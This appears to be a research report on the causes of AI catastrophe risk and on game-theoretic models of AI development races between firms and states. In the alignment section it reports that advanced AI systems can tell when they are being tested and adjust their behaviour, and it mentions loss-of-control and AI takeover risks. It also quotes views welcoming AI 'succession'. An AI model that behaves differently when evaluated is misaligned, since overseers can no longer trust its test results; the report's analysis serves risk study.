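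A warning about AI can help sell it and also be true. Lovely notes that nearly 700 people signed the 2023 statement on extinction, most of them academics, and that only one ran a publicly traded company. This is good evidence that the fear didn't start as a marketing campaign by the technology giants. It doesn't rule out a commercial motive for the heads of OpenAI and the other leading AI companies, who also signed.

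A more practical complaint is that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Branko Marcetic argues in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) that nobody needs to wait for a catastrophe, because AI is already doing damage. A caption to the article adds that exaggerating AI's abilities has encouraged people to use it in war and health care before it is ready. Many people who worry about extinction gave Lovely the usual reply, that AI can do harm now and still end the world later. They compare themselves to climate campaigners, whom few people accuse of distracting from oil spills.

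The two groups sometimes want the same laws. Timnit Gebru, a prominent researcher on AI's present harms and a critic of the AI safety movement, called for stronger whistleblower protection, and so did GovAI, a safety think tank. In other cases they want different laws. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required developers to share safety tests only for models that were probably larger than any they had trained. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, called thresholds of this kind a "massive carveout". So the distraction can be real, but it isn't evidence about how likely extinction is.

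People can also oppose the companies without settling this dispute. According to its summary, Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist* asks why "ruthless private companies" should have so much power over the future, whether or not AI leads to extinction.

### State rivalry

Nationalising the AI companies would remove their shareholders, but they would still have foreign rivals. If state rivalry is the main cause of the risk, a publicly owned AI project could be just as reckless as a private one, and perhaps more so if the military ran it. The Communist Party USA's article *Nationalization* rejects nationalisation partly because AI and its effects on workers cross national borders.

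Rendall and colleagues identify three risks in a race between the United States and China: being overtaken, war, and loss of control.

The obvious risk is being overtaken, since at most one country can win and it might not be the United States. This risk is also the usual argument for racing, even though both countries end up worse off if both do.

AI could lead to war by making military power hard to measure. Governments can't count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, so both sides might think they would win. Each might also fear that the other's AI will soon be able to find its submarines or shoot down its missiles, which would make its nuclear weapons useless. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could stop even a superintelligence from doing this. Rendall and colleagues answer that leaders who wrongly feared a first strike could still be quick to shoot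 in a crisis. They think a deliberate attack to stop a rival's AI programme is less likely, because governments tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and both sides have nuclear weapons. Such an attack would become more likely if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very fast.

This risk doesn't depend on capitalism or on misaligned AI. Two socialist states whose AI systems obeyed them perfectly could still fight a nuclear war over which of them was ahead.

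States that race, like companies that race, risk losing control of AI because they neglect safety work. A race between states also encourages secrecy and makes it harder for rivals to do safety research together. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control rather than fall behind.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, drew the opposite conclusion in 2024. He wanted the United States to race hard, because a country with a healthy lead can use part of it to work on safety and then negotiate an international agreement from a position of strength. He has a point, since a country that is a year ahead can delay for six months and stay ahead, which a country with a one-month lead can't do. But the lead helps only if the leader stops to use it, and Rendall and colleagues find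 little sign that the Trump administration cares much about alignment. The plan also requires China to accept defeat without starting a war, and an American monopoly on superintelligence could make a dictatorship possible in the United States.

If state rivalry is the main cause, a treaty should do more good than a change of ownership. Rendall and colleagues doubt that restrictions on developing superintelligence could last forever, since better algorithms will probably let people build it on ordinary hardware. They have more hope for joint safety research, which would make it more likely that whoever builds superintelligence first knows how to align it.

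### China as a test

China looks like a useful test, because dozens of AI companies compete there under a party-state that can restrain them. Rendall and colleagues find no clear public sign that Beijing is pushing those companies towards superintelligence as fast as possible, as we might expect if state rivalry were driving everything. They don't see the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that almost all of the talk about a Chinese race to superintelligence has come from people linked to the United States. Lovely reported in 2024 that China had moved faster than any other major country to regulate AI.

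This is only weak evidence against the idea that rivalry forces every great power to race, because a government with a secret project wouldn't announce it. Even if China isn't racing now, Rendall and colleagues think it could feel compelled to start if American leaders keep insisting there is a race.

China is less useful for testing the Marxist account because its companies want profits and its government has a powerful rival. If Chinese companies neglected safety, a Marxist could blame the market and a theorist of international relations could blame rivalry with the United States. Watching how the Chinese government responds to changes in its position would help separate the two explanations. If it relaxed its safety rules whenever Chinese models fell further behind, that would suggest rivalry was the stronger pressure. Keeping the rules even then would suggest that the party-state was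 restraining the effects of both the market and the rivalry.

### Competition of any kind

The Soviet Union abolished capitalism and still built nuclear weapons, along with a large, illegal biological weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. A socialist state with a capitalist enemy has plenty of reasons to develop dangerous technology quickly.

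Some people go further and say that a communist world government would face the same problem. It would have no foreign enemies, but its laboratories would still compete for budgets and its officials for promotion. A laboratory head who asked for two more years of testing could lose funding to a colleague who promised results by spring. This is why A. Nobody, despite the essay's title, blames competition in general.

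One reply is that capitalism might still make the danger much worse, even if other systems also produce it, because the strength of competition matters as well as its existence. Investors who expect AI to make them rich have a strong personal reason to spend heavily on it, while an official who approves the same spending gets little of the profit. A government also has to worry about unemployment, unrest and the cost of disasters, which a company can largely leave to others.

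The other reply is that a world government would have the authority that rival states lack, so it could order its laboratories to stop. But the order would have to come in time, and its leaders would give it only if they knew about the danger.

The Chernobyl accident of April 1986 happened at a nuclear power station that the Soviet state owned and that had no commercial competitor. The reactor's design had two serious faults. It could gain power as its cooling water turned to steam, and if operators inserted the control rods from a fully raised position, the rods could briefly speed up the reaction instead of slowing it. Soviet engineers had seen signs of these problems in an accident near Leningrad in 1975 and in tests in 1983, but the crew at Chernobyl didn't know how dangerous the faults were.

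The crew planned to run a safety test during the day, but a grid controller in Kyiv delayed it for hours because the region needed electricity, so the night shift ran it. The reactor was unstable, and the crew had disabled some of its protections. When they pressed the emergency shutdown button, the power surged and the reactor exploded.

People can cut corners with a dangerous technology even without market competition. In this case no company was trying to beat another to market, but demands for output and a habit of secrecy were enough. Public ownership didn't solve the externality problem either. The Soviet state had to pay for much of the damage, which should have given it a reason to be careful, but a government can't weigh a risk properly if its own officials hide it.

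Chernobyl alone can't show that planned economies are as dangerous as market economies, because that comparison requires accident rates. It also doesn't rule out state rivalry as a cause, because the reactor's design descended from reactors that made plutonium for bombs, and some of the secrecy came from the weapons programme. The accident was also far smaller than what this report means by a catastrophe.

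### The technology itself

A 2023 position paper by prominent AI researchers, which Lovely quotes, states that "no one currently knows how to reliably align AI behavior with complex values". If this is the main problem, ending competition wouldn't be enough to prevent a catastrophe.

Rendall and colleagues give several reasons why alignment is hard. Developers may specify the wrong objective. Training rewards a system for what it does, and many different goals can produce the same good behaviour during training. Advanced systems can also often tell when they are being tested, and sometimes adjust their behaviour. So a monopolist could test a system for five years, see nothing wrong, and discover after releasing it that it had learned the wrong goal.

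A monopolist has the big advantage of being able to wait, but some people in that position wouldn't want to. Lovely reports that Google's co-founder Larry Page called superintelligent AI "just the next step in evolution", and that Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning, said that "we should not resist succession" by it. Somebody with these beliefs might build a dangerous system even without a rival or a need for money.

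Having many developers can be dangerous even if none of them is trying to win. Suppose a system is unsafe and each careful developer has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe. The chance that somebody releases it is 10% with one developer and 41% with five, if they make their mistakes independently. Rendall and colleagues call this the "unilateralist's curse", because the least cautious actor decides for everyone. A monopoly would remove this problem, but everyone would then depend on one organisation's judgement.

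If technical difficulty is the main cause of alignment failures, we should expect serious ones even in projects that take their time. We have hardly any evidence on this because all the leading developers are in a hurry. Nobody can be very confident about how hard alignment is, either. Rose Hadshar, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, reviewed the evidence in 2023 and found it hard to be extremely confident either that AI seeking power for misaligned goals poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

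### Dividing the blame

It is tempting to ask what percentage of the risk is due to capitalism, to state rivalry or to technical difficulty. There is usually no answer, because these causes make each other worse. Here are some made-up probabilities of catastrophe:

| | Alignment is easy | Alignment is hard |
|---|---|---|
| **No race** | 1% | 5% |
| **Race** | 3% | 30% |

When there is a race and alignment is hard, the risk is 29 percentage points higher than when neither is true. Ending the race would remove 25 of those points, or 86%. Making alignment easy would remove 27, or 93%. These shares add up to 179% because most of the extra risk requires both causes, so removing either one eliminates it.

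We could instead add the causes one at a time. If the race comes first, it adds 2 points and hard alignment adds 27. If hard alignment comes first, it adds 4 points and the race adds 25. So the race accounts for either 7% or 86% of the increase, depending on the order, and averaging the two orders gives it 47%. That average doesn't measure the effect of ending the race, which would be a reduction of 25 points.

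Fixed shares would make sense if the effects were additive. If the bottom-right figure were 7%, the race would add 2 points whether alignment was easy or hard, and its share of the increase would always be a third.

Both causes in the table count as the main cause under the test used at the start, under which competition is to blame for whatever risk would disappear without it. Chernobyl also had two main causes in this sense, because the explosion would not have happened without both the operators' actions and the reactor's design. International investigators at first blamed mainly the operators and later put more weight on the design.

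Capitalism and state rivalry are even harder to separate, because each can strengthen the other. The AI Now Institute describes how the idea of an arms race with China makes any limit on corporate power look like a threat to national security. Rendall and colleagues add that the technology industry does much of the lobbying that promotes this idea. Companies may therefore exaggerate the rivalry to avoid regulation, and China's response may then make it real.

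It is more useful to ask how much a particular change would lower the risk if everything else stayed the same. For example, if the government owned every American AI company, the companies would no longer face pressure from shareholders, but the government would still be competing with China and nobody would know any more about alignment.

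## One-shot models of an AI race

In a one-shot model, each developer chooses once between speed and safety and can't revise that choice after seeing what the others did. This is a big simplification, because real developers revise their plans constantly, but it lets us calculate exactly what each developer would do and see which assumptions the answer depends on.

### Racing to the Precipice

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, describe several teams racing to build the first powerful AI:

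1. Each team has a capability *c*, somewhere between 0 and a maximum *μ*.
2. Each team picks a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down.
4. The winner's AI works with probability *s*. Otherwise there is a disaster, which is equally bad for everyone.

A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely. Enmity, *e*, measures how much a team minds a rival's success. A team doesn't care who wins if *e* = 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if *e* = 1.

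Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, enmity is 1, and the leader has a capability of 0.8 against the runner-up's 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.7, its score is 0.1. The runner-up can beat that by choosing a safety level just below 0.4, which gives it almost a 40% chance of success. It gets nothing if the leader wins, so it takes the gamble. The leader therefore has to cut its safety level to 0.3, which raises its score to 0.5. The runner-up can't beat that score even with no precautions.

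Suppose the leader has a lead of *Δ* and chooses safety level *s*, and the teams' enmity is *e*. The runner-up can win only by choosing a safety level below *s* − *Δ*, so winning is worth slightly less than *s* − *Δ* to it at best, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The runner-up therefore gives up if *s* is no higher than *Δ*/*e*. The leader chooses *Δ*/*e*, or complete safety if its lead is larger than *e*. At full enmity (*e* = 1), the leader's safety equals its lead.

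Now suppose that each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Two teams' capabilities split that range into three gaps with an average length of 1/3, and the lead is one of those gaps. The leader's average safety is therefore 1/3, and the average risk of disaster is 2/3. With five teams there are six gaps, so the average risk is 5/6.

These alarming numbers aren't estimates of the risk from AI, because the model is built so that all of the risk comes from competition. A team with no rivals would choose complete safety and never cause a disaster. The model leaves out the possibility that a careful team could fail because alignment is hard.

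The assumption of full enmity also matters a lot. With two teams, lowering enmity from 1 to 0.1 reduces the risk from 67% to about 10%. If the disaster is human extinction, a company with an enmity of 1 would consider a competitor's success as bad as everyone dying. A government that expects its rival to conquer it might come closer to that view than a company would.

Sharing the prize is one way to reduce enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) models a race in which every firm promises to donate part of any enormous profits from AI. If firms promise half of the prize to causes they value as highly as their own profits, enmity falls by half. For two firms that start at full enmity, this cuts the risk from 67% to 42%. Bova and colleagues find that firms often gain by signing up, especially when the race is dangerous. But they acknowledge that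 the winner might be powerful enough to disrupt any legal attempt to make it pay.

### Knowing how close the rivals are

Armstrong and colleagues also ask what happens when teams know less. Their formulas give these risks for two teams:

| Maximum capability | Enmity | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
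| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 10 | 1 | 0% | 1% | 10% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

A higher maximum capability means that talent and resources matter more, compared with what a team can gain by skimping on safety.

Ignorance is safest because a team that knows nothing can't tell whether cutting its precautions would change the result. Cutting them would mean accepting a higher risk of disaster in exchange for the small chance that its rival is just ahead. A runner-up that knows it is slightly behind can work out exactly how much safety it has to give up to take the lead.

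When each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams take the big risks. A reckless team wins only if all of its rivals are weak too, which is rare when capabilities vary widely. Adding teams can even lower the risk. With a maximum capability of 10 and full enmity, the risk is 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five. The risk is higher when every team knows every other team's capability, because two strong teams with similar capabilities will also race dangerously.

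The last row of the table shows that public information can also reduce the risk. A team that is far ahead can see that it is safe to slow down, whereas a team that knows only its own capability has to allow for a strong rival. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) cites a possible example from the atomic bomb, Albert Einstein's remark that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

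Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that the team with the highest score always wins. In their model, the chance of winning depends on the size of the lead and on how decisive the race is. With a lead of 0.1, the stronger state wins 52% of the time at a decisiveness of 1, 73% at 10, and almost always at 100. They find that public information is more dangerous than private information only when decisiveness is high. When decisiveness is lower, cutting safety only slightly improves a state's chance of winning a close race, and the benefit of discovering a large gap matters more.

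They expect races to be more decisive when the new technology is an improved version of an existing one. That could describe AI if progress comes mainly from spending more on known methods. If progress depends on unpredictable new ideas, publishing how capable each state's systems are is probably safer than hiding it. Their model also allows the losing state's technology to cause a disaster. The more the loser affects safety, the higher the risk, partly because each state relies on the other's precautions.

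### More firms and more resources

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. They find that splitting the same total resources among more firms brings AGI sooner and makes doom more likely when AGI arrives.

A single firm with all the resources has no rivals, so its only reason to hurry is to enjoy the benefits earlier. If two equal firms share the resources, each can gain by taking a prize that would otherwise go to the other. With ten firms, each starts with only a tenth of the chance of winning, so a firm that wins takes nearly all of the prize from its rivals. Each firm therefore moves resources from safety to speed.

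The model also has a critical market size. With fewer firms than this, each expects to gain from AGI, but with more, firms race even though they expect AGI to make them worse off on average. As an example with made-up numbers, suppose a safe win is worth 1 to the winner, every firm loses 2 in a doom outcome, and the chance of doom is 10%. With *n* equal firms, each expects 0.9/*n* − 0.2, which is 0.025 for four firms and −0.02 for five.

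The fifth firm still has a reason to race. Its expected payoff is −0.02 if it stays in, but −0.2 if it drops out and the others continue at the same risk, because it would face the same risk of doom with no chance of the prize. Dziuda says in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

When every firm has more resources, AGI always comes sooner. Doom becomes less likely below the critical market size and more likely above it. This is probably because firms want AGI soon below the cutoff and later above it. Below it, firms with plenty of resources can put a larger share of them into safety, since AGI will come soon anyway. Above it, the wish for delay holds firms back a little, but when every firm has plenty of resources, one firm's restraint hardly delays AGI, so it might as well try to win.

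This complicates proposals to limit the computing power available to AI companies. In a market with few firms, a limit could leave them with less to devote to safety. Dziuda suggests that governments might reduce the number of competitors and give each one more support. This would worry anyone who fears concentrated power, and it could backfire if too many firms remain. Nobody knows where the cutoff is. In the example above, it falls between four and five firms, but lowering the chance of doom from 10% to 1% moves it to between 49 and 50.

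In this model, a firm may sincerely want a rule that slows everyone down, including itself, and still race until the rule exists. UChicago News also reports the more hopeful result that if one firm can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down. A cautious government project could have the same effect.

### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma?

In *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the think tank RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) give an exact condition for each game. Two countries each choose whether to race. The first to build AGI gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. A country that doesn't race while the other does has a smaller chance, *x*. If either country races, both lose *c* because of the extra danger.

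A country that races against a pacing rival raises its chance of winning from ½ to 1 − *x*. It therefore gains (½ − *x*)(*A* − *B*) and loses *c*. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger than the loss, and a trust dilemma, which they call a coordination game, if the loss is larger.

For example, let *A* be 10, *B* be 2 and *x* be ¼. The gain from racing is then 2, and each country's expected payoffs are:

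| | The rival paces | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Danger costs 1: the country paces** | 6 | 3 |
| **Danger costs 1: the country races** | 7 | 5 |
| **Danger costs 3: the country paces** | 6 | 1 |
| **Danger costs 3: the country races** | 5 | 3 |

In the top half, racing is better whatever the rival does. In the bottom half, it is better only if the rival races.

Abraham and colleagues summarise their result as cooperation becoming more stable when the perceived costs of AGI exceed the first mover's advantage, but their formula sets a lower threshold. The advantage *A* − *B* is 8 in this example, yet any cost above 2 makes restraint stable, because racing improves a country's chances by only 25 percentage points.

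Mutual racing is an equilibrium in both halves of the table. The danger lowers both countries' payoffs once one of them races, and a second racer doesn't add to it. Abraham and colleagues suggest changing this assumption in later work. If the second racer lowered each payoff in the bottom half by another 3, two racing countries would get 0 each. Pacing against a racer would still give 1, so pacing would be better whatever the rival did.

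A country's choice depends on what its leaders believe the danger costs. If they think it costs 1 when it really costs 3, they will race, expecting to get 5, and end up with 3. Better evidence about the danger could stop this race even if the countries remained rivals.

### How beliefs about the risk change the game

A philosophy teacher's 2026 blog post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, uses the probability of doom to derive when the race switches between the two games. Let *W* be the value of winning with an aligned AI, *D* the size of the loss if the winner's AI escapes control, and *q* the probability that it does. If nobody builds the AI, everyone gets 0.

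Building it while the rival waits is worth (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*. This is negative when *q* is above *W*/(*W* + *D*), so a country that trusts its rival to wait would then rather wait too. The threshold is 50% if doom is as bad as winning is good, 10% if doom is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

It doesn't matter for this threshold how bad it is to lose the race, because nobody loses to a rival that isn't racing. The fear of losing does affect how much trust a country needs. Suppose winning is worth 1, losing to an aligned rival is worth −1, doom is worth −9, and two racers have equal chances:

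| Probability of doom | Race alone | Both race | Pace alone | Game | Trust needed to pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.50 | −0.45 | −1.40 | Prisoner's dilemma | No amount is enough |
| 11% | −0.10 | −0.99 | −1.88 | Trust dilemma | 90% |
| 20% | −1.00 | −1.80 | −2.60 | Trust dilemma | 44% |
| 50% | −4.00 | −4.50 | −5.00 | Trust dilemma | 11% |

The last column shows how likely the rival must be to pace for pacing to be the better choice. Just above the threshold, a country has to be almost certain that its rival will pace, so an agreement isn't necessarily easy to reach in a trust dilemma. Further evidence of danger makes an agreement much easier, even if the game remains a trust dilemma.

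The post answers the writer Hunter Ash, who thinks that deterrence can't work for AGI unless the probability of doom is "well north of 50%". A country can own nuclear weapons without firing them and retaliate if somebody else fires first, but Ash points out that a country attacked with AGI can't suddenly build its own in reply. This is a good reason to demand strict verification before agreeing to wait, but it doesn't show that a country would want to race against a rival it knew had stopped.

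A reader of the post argued that somebody who expects superintelligence to cure ageing might see winning as the difference between dying and living almost forever. If that person values winning as much as they fear doom, their threshold is 50%, even if everyone else's is 10%. So a race between a few ageing executives could be a prisoner's dilemma even if the same race between their countries would be a trust dilemma.

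### Does self-interest favour racing at all?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. They argue that this makes the race self-defeating, because such an advantage would increase the risks of war, loss of control and dictatorship at home.

In one example, American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if they build it, and a 20% chance that China will build it if they don't. If they think Chinese dominance would be as bad as losing control, they will build it, because 10% is less than 20%. An agreement that cut the chance of China building it to 5% would reverse that decision.

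Their payoff table seems to have two numbers swapped, since as printed it makes cooperation best even against a rival that defects. Correcting this gives the trust dilemma they describe, in which mutual cooperation is worth 10, defecting alone 2, mutual defection 1 and cooperating alone 0. A state with these payoffs should cooperate if it thinks its rival has more than a one-in-nine chance of cooperating. This threshold depends heavily on the value of mutual cooperation, and would rise to one in two if that value were 3.

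In Roussel and colleagues' model, the two countries can have different capabilities. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure they base loosely on surveys of AI researchers, and pausing carries none. They find four possible situations. Both countries pause if they fear catastrophe enough, and both race if they fear it too little, especially when their capabilities are nearly equal. Intermediate levels of fear can produce a trust dilemma or a situation called subversion, in which the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.

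Subversion is a problem for any agreement that relies on trust, because the laggard would race even if it were sure the leader had stopped. In this model, a pause is easier to sustain when winning matters less, so giving the loser a larger share of the benefits should help. A pause is also easier when neither side is sure it could win.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, go furthest and argue that racing isn't in anyone's interest. They start with a prisoner's dilemma and change its payoffs in two steps:

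| | Race alone | Both pace | Both race | Pace alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting that the winner can dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The first change reflects dangers such as nuclear war and AI takeover. Racing also leaves less time to deal with these dangers. If racing doubles the speed of development, safety researchers have half as long to study systems at each level of capability before better ones replace them.

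The second change reflects doubts about the prize. A country may need a very large lead to dominate the others, and rivals can shrink that lead by stealing the leader's models or sabotaging its data centres. A burst of progress could produce a large lead, but it would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its AI.

These payoffs don't yet show that a country should hold back. Racing and pacing are equally good against a rival that paces, and racing is better against one that races, so even a slight doubt that the rival will pace favours racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention that extinction may be much worse than a rival's victory, which would strengthen their case, but leave this out of the table. They also take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race.

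Instead they argue that a country's own restraint makes its rival less likely to race. With the payoffs in the bottom row, suppose the rival has a 20% chance of pacing if the country races. Pacing is then the country's better choice if it raises that chance above 47%. The country could try to achieve this through verified agreements, sanctions or threats of sabotage, but the rival can respond to the country's choice only if the rival moves second.

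## Models in which developers respond to each other over time

If one AI developer slows down, its rivals may slow down too, or they may use the time to overtake it. Three models of how this race unfolds over time differ on whether danger makes developers more careful. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) finds that the size of the catastrophe has no effect on the race. But Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, find that enough danger makes constant racing irrational. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) describes three labs that race at full speed, which leads to a 75% chance of catastrophe.

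Most of the disagreement comes from one assumption, which is how much safer everyone becomes when a single developer holds back.

### A catastrophe that cancels out

In Tan's model, two countries are close to deploying AGI. Deployment costs *I*. With probability *s* the AI is safe and creates a prize worth *V*. The follower gets a share *f* of the prize, and the leader, who deployed first, keeps the rest. If the AI isn't safe, there is a catastrophe that costs each country *D*. The expected payoffs are:

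- Leader: (1 − *f*)*sV* − (1 − *s*)*D* − *I*
- Follower: *fsV* − (1 − *s*)*D*

Subtracting the follower's payoff from the leader's gives (1 − 2*f*)*sV* − *I*, which is what a country gains by going first. The catastrophe term, (1 − *s*)*D*, is the same in both payoffs, so it cancels.

Suppose the prize is worth 10, deployment costs 1, the AI is 80% likely to be safe, and the follower gets nothing:

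| Cost of a catastrophe to each country | Deploy first | Let the rival deploy | Gain from going first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| 100 | −13 | −20 | 7 |
| 1,000 | −193 | −200 | 7 |

In the middle row, a country deploys even though it expects to lose 13, because it expects to lose 20 if its rival deploys instead. Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region". It runs from 1.25 to about 26 when the loss from a catastrophe is 100, and up to about 251 when the loss is 1,000. Here a worse catastrophe widens the range of prizes for which countries deploy at an expected loss, without deterring anybody.

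Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A country that doesn't launch a first strike normally avoids the war, so a more destructive war gives it a stronger reason to hold back. In his model of an AGI race, holding back doesn't protect a country from its rival's mistakes.

This depends on the assumption that if one country waits, the other deploys immediately and with the same risk. If neither deployed, both would get 0, which is much better than −13. Abraham and colleagues found that a large enough danger can make mutual restraint stable. Tan replies that they modelled the choice before a race begins, whereas he takes the rival's acceleration as given.

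Even after a race has begun, waiting might give safety research more time. Tan's model includes a formula in which AI becomes safer over time, but his result compares the two countries' payoffs at a single moment. Suppose the rival would deploy slightly later, raising the chance of safe AI from 80% to 81%. If a catastrophe means a loss of 1,000, a country expects to lose 190 by waiting and 193 by going first, so it waits. If a catastrophe means a loss of 100, it expects to lose 19 by waiting and 13 by going first, so it still races. A large enough catastrophe therefore deters racing, as long as waiting makes it even slightly less likely.

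The cost of a catastrophe, *D*, also matters if a country thinks its rival is more careless. Going first then has an extra benefit, which Tan calls the "saviour premium", equal to *D* multiplied by the difference in safety, so the people most afraid of AI can have the strongest reason to race. Tan cites Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman as leaders who have justified their companies' speed in this way, though they can't all be right that their rivals are more careless.

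Tan doubts that a limited AI disaster would frighten everyone into cooperating, as some people hope, because it would mainly raise people's estimates of *D*, which cancels out. It could also lower their estimates of *s*, which does affect the choice. But in the example above, going first is the better choice until the chance of safe AI falls to 10%, so the disaster would have to destroy nearly all confidence in the technology.

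Tan proposes two remedies, one of which is a liability that only the leader pays. If the leader owes *M* when its AI fails, its gain from going first falls by (1 − *s*)*M*, and nothing in the follower's payoff cancels this. In the example, a liability of 35 removes the whole gain of 7. To make the leader wait until the benefits to both countries outweigh the costs to both, *M* has to be 2*D*, because a catastrophe costs each country *D*.

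Tan acknowledges that no country or company could pay twice the cost of global ruin, and nobody could collect the money after human extinction. He therefore wants developers to deposit money in advance and lose it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything goes wrong. The deposit could be smaller than his formula suggests, because under the formula the leader pays only if the AI fails. For example, if a catastrophe would cost 100 and the AI has a 20% chance of causing one, losing 40 for certain is as strong a deterrent as the formula's penalty of 200.

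The other remedy is to share the prize. If the follower gets half, going first gains nothing and still costs *I*, so neither country has a reason to hurry. Smaller shares work less well. In the example, the follower must get about 44% of the prize for its rival to stop wanting to go first, and about 49% for the timing to be best for both countries. The winner might refuse to hand over the follower's share, as with the donations that Bova and colleagues describe.

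### Two firms and a safety threshold

Fudenberg and Koh let firms change their minds at any time:

1. Two firms choose how fast to develop AI, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed).
2. A safety threshold rises at a fixed speed *g*, which is less than 1. It represents progress in alignment research and in the institutions that manage AI.
3. While the more capable firm is above the threshold, a disaster can happen at any time and would end both firms' profits permanently.
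4. Each unit of progress raises a firm's own profits by a proportion *α* and lowers its rival's by a smaller proportion *β*.

Firms that pace rise together with the threshold and face no risk. Suppose firms discount the future at 5% a year, their profits grow by 4% a year if both race (*α* − *β* = 0.04), and safety advances at half speed (*g* = 0.5). If both pace, their profits grow by 2% a year, so their future profits are worth 1/(0.05 − 0.02), or about 33 times this year's. If both race and face a constant annual hazard *h*, their future profits are worth 1/(0.01 + *h*) times this year's.

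| Annual hazard when racing | Value of pacing | Value of racing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 33 | 67 |
| 1% | 33 | 50 |
| 2% | 33 | 33 |
| 4% | 33 | 20 |

Both firms do better by pacing than by racing once the hazard exceeds 2%, and permanent pacing becomes a possible equilibrium at the same point. A firm at the threshold can always get at least the value of racing by racing alone, so it will keep pacing only if pacing is worth at least as much.

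But racing doesn't stop being an equilibrium at 2%. When both firms speed up together, each gains from its own progress and loses from its rival's, so its profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), which is 2% a year. A firm that is ahead of a rival that always races can't prevent the rival's progress. It therefore compares the hazard with the full benefit of its own extra progress, (1 − *g*)*α*. If *α* is 0.10 and *β* is 0.06, this is 5% a year. So there are three ranges:

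| Annual hazard | Can both firms pace permanently? | Can both firms always race? |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2% | No | Yes |
| Between 2% and 5% | Yes | Yes |
| Above 5% | Yes | No |

The middle range is a trust dilemma that continues over time, so neither firm can bring about pacing by slowing down alone. If the firms are level and the rival keeps racing, slowing down doesn't reduce the hazard, because the hazard depends on the more capable firm. A firm with a small lead can reduce the hazard briefly by slowing down, but it loses the lead. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, this earns it about 1.5% less than racing.

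When the hazard is below 2% a year, both firms earn more if both race than if both pace, so they aren't in a trap. The danger is then purely an externality. An agreement between the firms wouldn't reduce it, since they would agree to race. A constant hazard of 1% a year gives a 39% chance of disaster within 50 years. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find it easier to pace if they cared about other people's losses.

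Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs, because firms would give up less growth by keeping to the threshold. If the threshold rose at three-quarters of full speed instead of half, the cutoffs would fall from 2% to 1% and from 5% to 2.5%.

Firms can also wait too long to start pacing. If they are far above the threshold, they have to pause until safety catches up, and they remain in danger during the pause. With the numbers above and a hazard of 3%, the formulas imply that level firms would accept a pause of up to 6.4 years. If safety needed longer to catch up, they would race forever.

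### Hidden capabilities

AI companies often have models that are more capable than the ones they have released. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a delay before a firm's progress affects its profits, creates risk and becomes visible to its rival.

The threat of a race can keep both firms pacing. Each firm paces as long as it sees its rival pacing, and races forever if it sees the rival cheat. Delay in seeing a rival's progress weakens this threat. If progress stays hidden for two years, a firm that cheats has two years to build a lead before its rival responds, and the response can't take that lead away.

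With the same *α* and *β* as before, their formula gives these limits:

| Annual hazard | Longest delay at which pacing survives |
|---|---|
| Below 2% | Pacing isn't possible |
| 2.2% | 2.2 years |
| 3% | 11.8 years |
| 5% or more | Any delay |

These delays are long because profits in the example grow slowly. If everything happened ten times as fast, the two limits in the middle would be about three months and 14 months. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could let outside evaluators such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, track their unreleased systems. A firm would then have less to gain by cheating.

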